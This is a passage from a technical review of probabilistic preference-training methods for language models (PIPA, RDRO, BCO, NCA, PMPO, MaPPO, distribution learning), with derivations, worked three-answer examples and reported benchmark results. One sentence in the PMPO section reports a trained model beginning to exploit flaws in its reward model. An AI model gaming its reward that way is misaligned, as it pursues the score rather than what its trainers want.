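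They trace the spikes to the ratio between the probabilities of an answer among rejected and accepted ones, which has no upper limit because the two groups often consist of different texts. Their own method, Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), compares accepted answers with the mixture of all answers. If s is the assumed share, the pushes are

1 − (1 + s) · f/(f + ref) for an accepted answer (upwards)
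(1 − s) · f/(f + ref) for a rejected answer (downwards)

When s = 0.5 and a rejected answer has become 1.98 times as likely as under the reference model, PIPA-M's push is 99 and RDRO's is 0.33. The two losses still have the same optimum if the constraint is true. Ordinary gradient clipping would be a worse remedy because it shrinks a batch's combined gradient only after one extreme answer has determined its direction.

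Wang and colleagues do not report spikes. PIPA-M can lower g as well as f(y) after a surprising rejection, which DDRO can't do, and this may make its training steadier.

### What the two losses converge to

Graders accept answer y with true probability h(y). A conditional likelihood is highest when the predicted probability equals h(y) for every answer. A flexible enough model can achieve this under either constraint, because it can adjust both f and g.

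For PIPA-M, setting f(y)·g/ref(y) equal to h(y) gives f(y) = ref(y)·h(y)/g. Since f must add up to 1, g has to be the sum of ref(y)·h(y) over all answers, and

f(y) = ref(y)·h(y) / Σ ref·h

For PIPA-N, the odds must equal h(y)/(1 − h(y)), so

f(y) ∝ ref(y) · h(y)/(1 − h(y))

The odds are proportional to a(y)/b(y), the answer's probability among accepted answers divided by its probability among rejected ones. PIPA-N therefore converges to the same distribution as DPO with β = 1. DPO with β = 0.1 raises this ratio to the tenth power, which neither PIPA estimator does because neither has a β.

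In the example, h is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. With the original reference model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the products for PIPA-M are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. The products for PIPA-N are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.067, which add up to 1.117. With a perfectly trained SFT model as the reference, the calculation starts from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) instead:

| | A | B | C | Learned g | Graders would accept |
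|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 53.5% |
| PIPA-M, original reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 53.5% |
| PIPA-N, original reference | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 55.2% |
| PIPA-M, SFT reference | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 55.6% |
| PIPA-N, SFT reference | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 56.6% |

The last column is the share of the model's answers that graders would accept. Only PIPA-M with the original reference recovers the distribution of accepted answers, because the constraint is true only in that case. The other three overshoot this distribution and produce answers that graders accept more often. The error in the constraint also affects g, which should be 0.5.

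Both optima can also be read as solutions to RLHF, whose best model is proportional to ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. With β = 1, PIPA-M's reward is log h(y) and PIPA-N's is the log odds, log(h(y)/(1 − h(y))). The two rewards differ most for answers that graders almost always accept. Raising the chance of acceptance from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to PIPA-M's reward but 2.40 to PIPA-N's, so PIPA-N favours the answers most likely to be accepted much more strongly.

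On this reading, the reference model doesn't have to match the distribution of answers in the data, because the chance that graders accept a given answer doesn't depend on where it came from. If the data cover all the answers, PIPA-M with any reference converges to the distribution of that reference's accepted answers.

PIPA-N handles changes in the balance of the data better than PIPA-M. Discarding half of the rejected answers at random doubles every answer's odds of acceptance. PIPA-N can account for this by changing only g, leaving f unchanged. PIPA-M can't, because doubling the odds doesn't multiply every h(y) by the same number. With the original reference model, PIPA-M's estimate moves from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.57, 0.31, 0.12).

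### Answers that are always right or always wrong

In maths, the label of a solution never varies. Suppose a program always accepts A and B and always rejects C, and the reference model is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If PIPA-M's constraint holds strictly, the optimum is (0.625, 0.375, 0) with g = 0.8. The product f(y)·g then equals ref(y) for both correct answers, so the optimum lies exactly at the limit the constraint allows.

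But the code clips p only for rejected answers, and the program never rejects A or B, so training can cross the limit without penalty. For accepted answers the loss is −log f(y) − log g plus a constant. It is lowest when g = 1 and f is the SFT estimate, which is the frequencies of A and B in the accepted data. The rejected answers only push the probability of C toward zero, and SFT already gives C none.

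PIPA-N constrains the probabilities even less. As g approaches 1, the odds grow without limit for any correct answer that keeps some probability. If f(C) also shrinks fast enough, the loss approaches zero however the remaining probability is divided between A and B.

When a program checks whole solutions, neither loss gives a flexible model more information about the correct solutions than SFT does. Any benefit must come from the limits of a real network, which applies what it learns on one problem to others and stops training long before it reaches an optimum. Labelling individual tokens changes the analysis, because many correct and incorrect solutions begin with the same tokens.

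### Binary Classifier Optimization

PIPA-N is not the first method to train a language model as a classifier of single answers. Two methods from 2024 use nearly the same formula with a different intercept:

| Method | Log odds | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) | β · log-ratio − δ | One value for all prompts |
| Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) | β · log-ratio | None |
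| PIPA-N | log-ratio + log[g/(1 − g)] | Learned for each prompt |

BCO, the method of Jung and colleagues, sets δ halfway between the average rewards of accepted and rejected answers. In practice they use a moving average over recent batches. A single δ is a problem when accepted and rejected answers come from different kinds of prompt. In their example, a model writes well but codes badly, so users' thumbs-up ratings come mostly from writing prompts and thumbs-down ratings mostly from coding prompts. The classifier can then fit many of the labels by lowering the probability of answers to coding prompts in general, including good ones.

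Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each rejected answer. The weight is its prompt's frequency in the accepted data divided by that prompt's frequency in the rejected data. If coding prompts make up 10% of the accepted data and 40% of the rejected data, a rejected coding answer has a weight of one quarter. They estimate the weights with a small text classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether it comes from the accepted data.

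To test this, they simulated users' ratings from GPT-4's scores for answers by GPT-3.5, with a thumbs-up for the top score and a thumbs-down for anything lower. They trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on the result and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's:

| Training | Wins against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.18% |
| With δ | 13.75% |
| With weights | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

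Both together gain about four points, roughly the sum of the separate gains. In another experiment, one task supplied mostly accepted answers and another mostly rejected ones. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of answer, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than SFT on the task with mostly rejected answers, but full BCO still did better than SFT.

PIPA's learned share addresses the same problem differently. If g is 0.8 for writing prompts and 0.2 for coding prompts, the intercept accounts for the high failure rate of coding answers, and the log-ratio only has to separate the coding answers that fail from those that don't. A flexible intercept is risky when each prompt has only one answer in the data, because the network can fit every label by adjusting g, leaving f little to learn. Wang and colleagues did not include BCO among their baselines, so their experiments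 don't show which approach works better.

### Noise Contrastive Alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, began with answers that have numerical rewards, such as marks out of ten from GPT-4. The distribution they want to reach is the best model under RLHF. They imagine a fair coin toss that decides whether an answer comes from this target distribution or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it comes from the target is

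f(y)/[f(y) + ref(y)] = σ(log[f(y)/ref(y)])

where f now stands for the target. This is PIPA-N's formula with g = 0.5. NCA needs no intercept because the coin is fair by construction. In practice Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β, as in DPO.

Write u for the resulting reward of the accepted answer in a pair and v for that of the rejected one. The NCA loss is

−log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u) − ½ log σ(−v)

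PIPA-M counts each accepted answer once as a sample from the target and again, with half the weight, as a sample from the reference model. The second use limits how far training raises the answer's probability. At β = 1, training stops raising it when it reaches twice the answer's probability under the reference model. PIPA-N has no such limit because it uses only rejected answers as samples from the reference model.

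At β = 1, the NCA loss is also the RDRO loss with a share of one half, which Takahashi and colleagues derived two years later from the constraint on all answers. On data that satisfy this constraint, such as the three-answer example, NCA therefore converges to the distribution of accepted answers, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while PIPA-N converges to (0.67, 0.27, 0.06).

Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems. They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and the larger Mixtral 8×7B:

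| | MATH | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | HumanEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT only | 5.8 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 6.4 | 12.1 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| 7B, NCA | 11.7 | 32.3 | 65.3 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| 8×7B, SFT only | 40.1 | 57.6 | 85.9 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| 8×7B, DPO | 35.3 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| 8×7B, NCA | 41.6 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

GSM-Plus and SVAMP consist of school-level word problems, and HumanEval tests programming. NCA's average was 10.2 points higher than DPO's for the smaller model and 7.8 points higher for the larger one. Rejected answers probably contributed less than these gaps suggest. The smaller model had gone through SFT on general conversations, so NCA was also its first training on UltraInteract's correct solutions. About 86% of its improvement over SFT came from SVAMP and ASDiv, a similar test of simple word problems.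 The larger model had already gone through SFT on the correct solutions. NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points, so most of NCA's lead over DPO came from DPO lowering the average.

On general requests the differences were smaller. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on UltraFeedback, using all four answers to each prompt and their ratings. NCA scored 7.52 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, against 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.12 for KTO. They recommend NCA for maths and programming, where few answers are good and the model should stay close to the ones in the data.

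### The intercept and the fall in accepted answers

Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's success in reasoning to the probability of accepted answers, which rose during NCA training and fell during DPO training. DPO's loss stays the same when u and v fall together, but NCA's loss on the accepted answer always increases when u falls below its starting value.

A learned intercept weakens this protection. If the log-ratios of all the dataset's answers to a prompt fall by 2 while g's log odds rise by 2, PIPA-N's predictions and loss stay the same. The model could therefore move probability from the accepted answers to texts outside the dataset, as in DPO. PIPA-M allows less of this because g can't exceed 1. If g starts at 0.5, its rise can offset a fall of at most log 2 (about 0.69) in the log-ratios.

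The PIPA-N loss allows such a fall but does not necessarily cause it. Wang and colleagues plot the log-ratios of accepted and rejected answers for DPO but not for PIPA, so it is unclear whether the fall happens in their PIPA-N runs.

### Fixing the share at one half

With g fixed at 0.5, PIPA-M correctly answers 62 fewer of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K and 195 fewer of the 5,000 in MATH. Wang and colleagues measured this on their DeepSeek-based model with 7 billion parameters, using unpaired solutions with labels for each step. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, though the results appear to come from single training runs. They also plot the probability that the second head gives to the correct labels, which rose steadily from 0.5 to roughly 0.6 over the first 300 training steps. This is a modest gain, since a constant guess would score 0.6 if about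 80% of the tokens had the same label.

The ablation changes several things at once, so the reason for the drop isn't clear. With g fixed at 0.5, the model can't account for differences in problem difficulty. The constraint also prevents any token from becoming more than twice as likely as under the reference model, at least where clipping doesn't interfere. The second head no longer trains the shared network to recognise mistakes, and that training might help the language model even if the value of g had no other use. The fixed version is also DDRO's basic loss applied to tokens, so unstable gradients could have contributed. One way to separate these explanations is to keep learning g but stop its gradient from reaching the shared network.

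### Replacing the reference model

Using reference models trained to match the two constraints tests the constraints more directly, but it did not raise accuracy either. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by five questions for PIPA-M and two for PIPA-N, which is too little to be meaningful. On MATH, it fell by 61 and 97 questions, respectively. The 97-question drop is about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so it may be real.

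Wang and colleagues blame insufficient training of the new reference models, since pretraining and fine-tuning usually concentrate on good text. How they made these models is somewhat unclear. According to the main text, they started from the released DeepSeek model, but according to the results caption, they trained the SFT model further. The difference matters because f starts as the SFT model. If the reference is a separately trained model, the two differ from the first step, and PIPA-M's f(y)·g may already exceed ref(y).

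If the SFT reference instead helps by selecting for good answers twice, PIPA's gains don't depend on the constraint being true. In the example, a reference that matches the constraint lowers the share of answers graders would accept from 55.6% to 53.5% for PIPA-M. For PIPA-N, a reference equal to the distribution of rejected answers, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), would lower it more, from 56.6% to 53.5%. PIPA-N also lost more on MATH.

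A third experiment gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues added an SFT term to PIPA-M, trained with one label for each whole answer. Accuracy fell from 79.08% to 78.24% on GSM8K and from 50.82% to 50.12% on MATH. The same term raised KTO's accuracy slightly, from 76.04% to 76.27% on GSM8K and from 46.72% to 47.96% on MATH. They argue that PIPA doesn't benefit because its loss is already well founded. A small drop would also be expected if the overshoot helps, because in the example an SFT term would pull PIPA-M from (0.67, 0.28, 0.05) back towards (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). PIPA-M's drops amount to 11 questions on GSM8K and 35 on MATH, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

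Measuring how well the reference models predict unseen answers of the relevant kind would help to decide between the two explanations. If the retrained models predict them better than the SFT model does, the constraints became more accurate without improving the results. If they predict them no better, the ablation did not test the constraints.

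## Other probabilistic methods that use rejected answers or prior rewards

In PIPA, the prior is a constraint on the distribution of answers and labels. In PMPO, it is the reference model, which gives the probability of each answer before anyone knows whether it is good. In MaPPO, it is a set of scores from a separate reward model. Alignment as distribution learning assumes that preferences reveal an ideal language model. It uses the reference model as an optional penalty, and its convergence guarantees do not require the reference model.

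### PMPO: treating a good answer as one that is not bad

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, set out to maximise the chance that graders accept what a model writes. The name PMPO stands for a preference-based version of MPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. For one prompt, let h(y) be the chance that graders accept answer y. The objective is then

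log Σ m(y) · h(y)

where m is the trained model. The best model under this objective always gives the answer with the highest h. PMPO moves towards it in steps of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of maximising a likelihood by improving a lower bound on it. For any distribution q over answers,

log Σ m(y) · h(y) = Σ q(y) log[m(y) · h(y)/q(y)] + KL(q ‖ m·h/Σ m·h)

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the objective.

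The expectation step holds m at the reference model and chooses q to make the KL divergence zero:

q(y) = ref(y) · h(y) / s

Here s is the sum of ref(y) · h(y), the share of the reference model's answers that graders accept. Bayes' rule gives q, the distribution of answers given that they are good, with the reference model as the prior. The maximisation step then holds q fixed and adjusts m. The only term that depends on m is Σ q(y) log m(y), which a flexible enough model maximises by matching q.

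PIPA-M also converges to this q. Li, Wang and Liu reach it by fitting the labels and learning s, whereas PMPO fits the answers directly. In the three-answer example, one step takes the model from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the new model becomes the reference, a second step gives (0.67, 0.28, 0.05), which is also what PIPA-M gives when its reference is a perfectly trained SFT model. After ten such steps, A's probability is 0.91.

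If the reference model wrote the labelled answers, the maximisation step amounts to SFT on the accepted ones. To use the rejected ones, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace h(y) with one minus the chance of rejection. With b(y) as the distribution of rejected answers, this gives

q(y) = [ref(y) − (1 − s) · b(y)] / s

Substituting this into Σ q(y) log m(y), and dropping constants and a common factor, gives a second objective with the same maximum:

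−Σ b(y) log m(y) − [1/(1 − s)] · KL(ref ‖ m)

PMPO combines the two versions and maximises

α · (average log m over accepted answers)
− (1 − α) · (average log m over rejected answers)
− β · KL(ref ‖ m)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two kinds of answer. β weights the penalty, whereas in DPO it multiplies a log-ratio. The KL divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one in RLHF, so it heavily penalises a model for assigning low probability to answers that the reference model often gives.

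### Why learning from rejected answers needs the KL term

A loss that only lowered the log-probability of rejected answers could decrease without limit. The KL term counteracts this because, up to a constant, −KL(ref ‖ m) is the SFT objective on the reference model's own answers. When the loss uses only rejected answers (α = 0), the rejected-answer term lowers log-probabilities with a total weight of 1 and the KL term raises them with a total weight of β, so the loss has no minimum if β is below 1.

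Experiments by Abdolmaleki and colleagues fit this calculation. They tried values of β from 0 to 2 on simulated robots. Training on rejected actions alone worked only when β was above 1, while training on accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every value.

The exact weight from the derivation, (1 − α)/(1 − s), differs between prompts, but PMPO uses one β for all of them. Suppose a program checks maths solutions and the trainer uses only the rejected ones, with β = 2. This β equals the exact weight for a problem that the reference model solves half the time. For a problem that it solves once in ten attempts, the exact weight is 1.11, so β = 2 holds the model too close to the reference. The optimum raises the share of correct solutions from 10% to only 20%, whereas the exact weight would raise it to 100%. For a problem that the reference model solves nine times in ten, the exact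 weight is 10, so β = 2 is too weak and the loss lowers the log-probability of wrong solutions without limit.

PMPO and PIPA-M also differ when data are limited. The sample of 24 answers used earlier has accepted counts of (6, 3, 2) and rejected counts of (4, 3, 6), so C appears too often in both groups. PIPA-M uses only the acceptance rates, which are correct, and recovers the true values (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). PMPO uses the counts, and with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact weight for s = 0.5, it gives (0.62, 0.32, 0.06). This is closer to the true values than SFT's (0.55, 0.27, 0.18). With rejected answers alone and β = 2, the total weight on C is 2 × 0.2 − 6/13 ≈ −0.06, so the loss drives C's probability towards zero.

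Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related condition for a method with no KL term. The method weights each answer's log-probability by its reward minus an adjustable baseline V. In theory, it guarantees improvement if V is no higher than the expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this condition requires the total upward push on accepted answers, s(1 − V), to be at least as large as the total downward push on rejected ones, (1 − s)V. In their tests on language models, giving more weight to high rewards than to low ones also worked better when the training data came from a different model.

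### Accepted answers, rejected answers or both

In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues generated four candidates at a time and labelled the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. Because half of the candidates were rejected, the exact weight for rejected-only training is 2, which is the value they used. All three versions of PMPO could find the minimum of standard test functions and control simulated robots. On the robot tasks, PMPO matched or outperformed MPO, which learns only from successes.

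Their clearest evidence on fixed data comes from a robot that stacks blocks. They had 140,000 recorded episodes and trained a network on all of them to estimate future reward. They then used it to label individual actions in the first 40,000 episodes. There was no reference model to compute the KL term, so imitation of all the recorded actions took its place:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
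| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

Rejected actions were far more useful here than accepted ones, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the data to make the effect strong. The labelled episodes contained few good actions and the full set contained many bad ones, so learning what to avoid could help a lot.

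The language experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and about 500,000 chat prompts. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and a reward model ranked them, so the training was online. Using both preferred and rejected answers raised the reward faster than using either kind alone, and was competitive with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but the margin shrank later in training as the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. This happened soonest when training used both kinds of answer.

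### MaPPO: reward scores as a prior

PMPO treats all rejected answers to a prompt alike, and DPO treats all pairs alike, even when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the accepted one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, use a reward model to distinguish close pairs from clear ones. Write u for β times the log-ratio of the accepted answer and v for β times that of the rejected one. The MaPPO loss on a pair is

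−log σ(u − Δ · v)

where Δ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Δ = 1, this is the DPO loss. With Δ = 0, the rejected answer drops out and the loss only raises the probability of the accepted one.

Lan and colleagues derive the loss from maximum a posteriori estimation, which maximises the likelihood multiplied by a prior. DPO's likelihood for a pair is e^u/(e^u + e^v), and they choose the prior

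(e^u + e^v) / (e^u + e^(Δv))

The numerator of the prior cancels the denominator of the likelihood, which leaves σ(u − Δv). This prior depends on which answer the annotator chose, whereas a prior usually expresses a belief about the model held before seeing the data. It also grows without limit as v increases, so it can't be a probability distribution. Lan and colleagues say that other forms would be acceptable and that they chose this one because it gives a simple loss. It makes more sense to think of Δ as a weight on the rejected answer.

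That weight discourages a fall in the probability of accepted answers. Suppose the log-probability of the accepted answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. The DPO loss decreases, but with Δ = 0.1, u − Δv changes by β · (−2 + 0.1 · 10) = −β, so the MaPPO loss increases.

One of the paper's examples asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers in the pair are correct, and their scores of 0.95 and 0.91 give a Δ of 0.04. The accepted answer's log-probability was −14.3 before training, −121.5 after DPO and −10.4 after MaPPO. The rejected answer's log-probability was −43.4 before training, −443.2 after DPO and −321.1 after MaPPO. This pair pushes the rejected answer down so weakly in MaPPO that most of the answer's fall under that method probably came from training on other pairs.

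Lan and colleagues also measured changes in log-probability per token on pairs held out from training:

| Difference in score | Method | Change, accepted | Change, rejected | Accepted answers that became less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | DPO | −0.183 | −0.435 | 78.2% |
| Up to 0.1 | MaPPO | +0.030 | −0.076 | 23.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | DPO | −0.156 | −0.503 | 57.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | MaPPO | −0.008 | −0.249 | 15.6% |

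For differences above 0.5, the methods differed by only two percentage points in the last column. This is good evidence that the weight works as intended.

For their main experiments, each model wrote eight answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model chose the best and the worst as a pair. Language models then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems:

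| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

The advantage was smaller in direct comparisons. When GPT-4.1 chose between the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, MaPPO won 52.9% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Results for three other sizes of Qwen were similar, so the advantage is probably real but modest. Human raters preferred MaPPO's answer for 59.4% of 1,000 prompts.

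On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 81.7% before training, 71.3% after DPO and 80.1% after MaPPO. MaPPO avoided most of the drop seen with DPO but did not improve on the model's original score. Llama 3 8B improved from 73.4% to 75.5% with DPO and to 79.5% with MaPPO.

MaPPO has more information than DPO because it uses the size of the difference in score as well as its sign. To see whether this explains the gains, Lan and colleagues tested RPO, a method that trains the model's implicit reward gap to match the reward model's gap. On Qwen2.5 7B, RPO beat DPO by less than one point on both benchmarks, so the way a method uses the scores matters. They did not test using the same Δ for every pair. That test would show how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from pushing less hard on rejected answers.

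### Alignment as distribution learning

MaPPO takes the reward model's scores as given. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue that the objective in which RLHF uses such scores "incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions". A revised version, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), describes a dilemma in choosing β, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model. A trainer would normally reduce β as data accumulate, but as β approaches zero, the best model under RLHF always gives the answer with the highest reward. If β stays fixed, the reference model continues to influence the result however much data there is.

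The alternative starts from an ideal language model t(y) and assumes that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

t(y₁)^γ / [t(y₁)^γ + t(y₂)^γ]

where γ is a positive number, usually below 1. This is the choice rule that Dumoulin and colleagues used in their density-estimation reading of DPO, with t^γ in place of the annotator's implicit distribution. The corresponding reward is γ log t(y), and the best model under RLHF is proportional to ref(y) · t(y)^(γ/β).

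Suppose that the ideal model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reference model gives them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and γ is 1. The model trained with RLHF then has probabilities (0.73, 0.22, 0.05) at β = 1, and it answers A more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. No value of β produces the ideal model's probabilities.

Yun and colleagues propose three objectives that do recover the ideal model under their assumption.

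Preference maximum likelihood (PMLE) fits the choice rule directly, with the trained model m in place of t. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(γ log[m(y⁺)/m(y⁻)])

This is DPO's loss without the reference model. In practice, the method adds a KL penalty that covers all answers, which requires the model to generate new answers during training. The penalty limits how much probability can move to answers outside the dataset, whereas DPO's loss does not.

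Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the language model to match the reward model's preference probability for each pair of answers. If the reward model gives one answer a 73% chance of winning, the loss is lowest when the language model also gives it 73%, so the gap between the answers doesn't keep growing.

Reverse KL minimisation trains the model to minimise KL(m ‖ t). With R for the fitted reward, this means maximising

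average R(y) + γ · H(m)

where H(m) is the entropy of the model, a measure of how varied its answers are. In practice the trainer also subtracts the RLHF penalty, so the method is RLHF with an added reward for variety. Without that penalty, it is equivalent to RLHF with a uniform distribution over all possible texts as the reference model. The reward model then has to give low scores to every kind of nonsense, which is a good reason to keep the penalty in practice.

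### What the guarantees depend on

For each objective, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the KL divergence of the trained model from the ideal one shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. The bound for PMLE, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

KL(t ‖ m) ≤ constant · (C/γ²) · log(N/δ)/n

N is the number of models that training chooses from, which must include the ideal model. C is larger when the data cover the ideal model's answers poorly. The bound for preference distillation has the same form. For reverse KL minimisation, C depends only on the reward models under consideration, which may form a smaller and simpler class. The paper presents this as the first theoretical explanation of why RLHF usually outperforms DPO, but a lower upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is lower.

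The constant is also very large because it grows exponentially with R, the furthest that any answer's log-probability can lie from the average. With R = 10, it exceeds 10³⁵, and the two correct answers in the printer example are too far apart for an R that small. The theorem therefore establishes the rate of convergence but is of little use for datasets of realistic size.

The choice of γ matters more for the argument about degenerate models. With a flexible enough model, PMLE can fit the same preferences equally well at any γ, but the resulting probabilities differ. If annotators prefer A, B and C in the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 0.33, PMLE gives them probabilities of (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) at γ = 1 and (0.67, 0.30, 0.03) at γ = 0.5. As γ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. The trainer still has to decide how concentrated the model should be, but does so through γ instead of β. Whether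 a deterministic model is a failure also depends on the task. If 60% of annotators prefer one explanation to another, an ideal assistant wouldn't necessarily give the less popular one 40% of the time.

In a simulation with ten prompts and ten answers per prompt, the error of reverse KL minimisation kept falling as the data grew, while RLHF's error levelled off above zero, even with the best β for each amount of data. The simulated preferences followed the assumed choice rule, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not whether annotators follow that rule.

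Real data gave smaller differences. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise online posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. They also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. They compared each method with its closest existing relative, which for preference distillation is REBEL, a method that matches the reward model's gaps using a squared error:

| Method | Summaries, 2.8B | Summaries, 6.9B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
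|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| PMLE | 49.1 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Reverse KL minimisation | 73.0 | 84.0 | – | – |

The new methods scored higher in every comparison, but their margins on summaries were only 1.0 to 3.4 points in a test of about 600 posts. The methods that used a reward model and fresh answers beat DPO and PMLE by more than 20 points. PMLE had a larger lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 8.5 points, but PMLE's KL penalty may account for much of that lead. In the summary experiments, the penalty used fresh answers and roughly halved the model's distance from the reference, while DPO trained only on the fixed pairs.

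## Labels on individual reasoning steps

PMPO, MaPPO and the distribution-learning objectives all score an answer as a whole. They therefore don't separate the good steps from the bad ones in a solution that starts well and then goes wrong, like solution B to the pens problem ("Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs cost £6.").

An answer-level label doesn't always penalise the correct steps in a wrong solution. Solutions A and B begin with the same sentence, so when DPO compares them, the log-ratios of that sentence cancel and only "£8" and "£6" affect the loss. If the accepted solution started from the price of one pen instead, the log-ratios would not cancel, and DPO would make a correct step less likely. KTO uses one answer at a time, so there is no cancellation within an example. If three wrong solutions and one right one begin with the same correct step, KTO with equal weights initially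 makes that step less likely.

### Tree search and judges

The step labels in *PIPA* come from *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), which uses tree search, with each partial solution as a point in the tree. The search adds possible next steps to promising points, follows some of them to a final answer, and uses the results to update the values of earlier steps. Each step's value, between −1 and 1, estimates how well solutions continuing from it turn out. An extra output layer on the language model predicts the values of unfinished solutions. Its predictions start near 0 because its parameters are initially random. After each round, the method trains the model and the extra layer together on solutions and values from the tree, then searches again.

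A simpler method is to sample several completions from a step and count how many reach the correct answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels a step 1 if it is consistent with a correct final answer across at least eight sampled completions. If that means all eight must reach the correct answer, a step from which the model succeeds 90% of the time would pass only 43% of the time.

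The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls tree search a common approach to labelling steps and also lists several methods that use a judge. A judge's label records whether a step is valid, while a search value measures whether the step tends to lead to a correct answer. A valid step can have a low value if it leads to a long, error-prone calculation, and a mistaken step can have a high value if the model usually corrects it later.

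Wang and colleagues label every step of a correct solution 1. In a wrong solution, they label a step 1 if its value is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a correct final answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of success. They chose a threshold of 0.5 over the more obvious 0 because a correct step in a wrong solution may still belong to a bad overall approach.

### Applying Bayes' rule at each token

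To use these labels, Wang and colleagues give every token the label of its step, or of the whole answer if the steps have none. Write cₜ for the label of token t. The probability of all the labels is a product of conditional probabilities:

p(c|x, y) = p(c₁|x, y) · p(c₂|x, y, c₁) · p(c₃|x, y, c₁, c₂) · …

They then assume that each label depends only on the prompt and the text up to and including its own token, which gives

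p(c|x, y) = p(c₁|x, y₁) · p(c₂|x, y₁, y₂) · p(c₃|x, y₁, y₂, y₃) · …

Bayes' rule applies to each factor as it did to whole answers, with the earlier text now part of the prompt:

p(cₜ=1|x, y₁…yₜ) = p(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, cₜ=1) · p(cₜ=1|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The language model supplies fₜ, the probability of the next token given that its label is 1. The second head supplies gₜ, the chance that the label is 1 before the token is known. PIPA-M sets the denominator equal to refₜ, the reference model's probability for the token. PIPA-N instead sets the token's probability among rejected tokens equal to refₜ. Their Algorithm 1 then works as follows:

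1. Start f and g from the SFT model and keep the reference model frozen.
2. For every token in a batch, compute the predicted chance of acceptance:
   - PIPA-M: Fₜ = fₜ · gₜ / refₜ
   - PIPA-N: Fₜ = fₜ · gₜ / [fₜ · gₜ + refₜ · (1 − gₜ)]
3. Add −log Fₜ to the loss for each token labelled 1 and −log(1 − Fₜ) for each token labelled 0.
4. Update f and g to reduce the loss, and move to the next batch.

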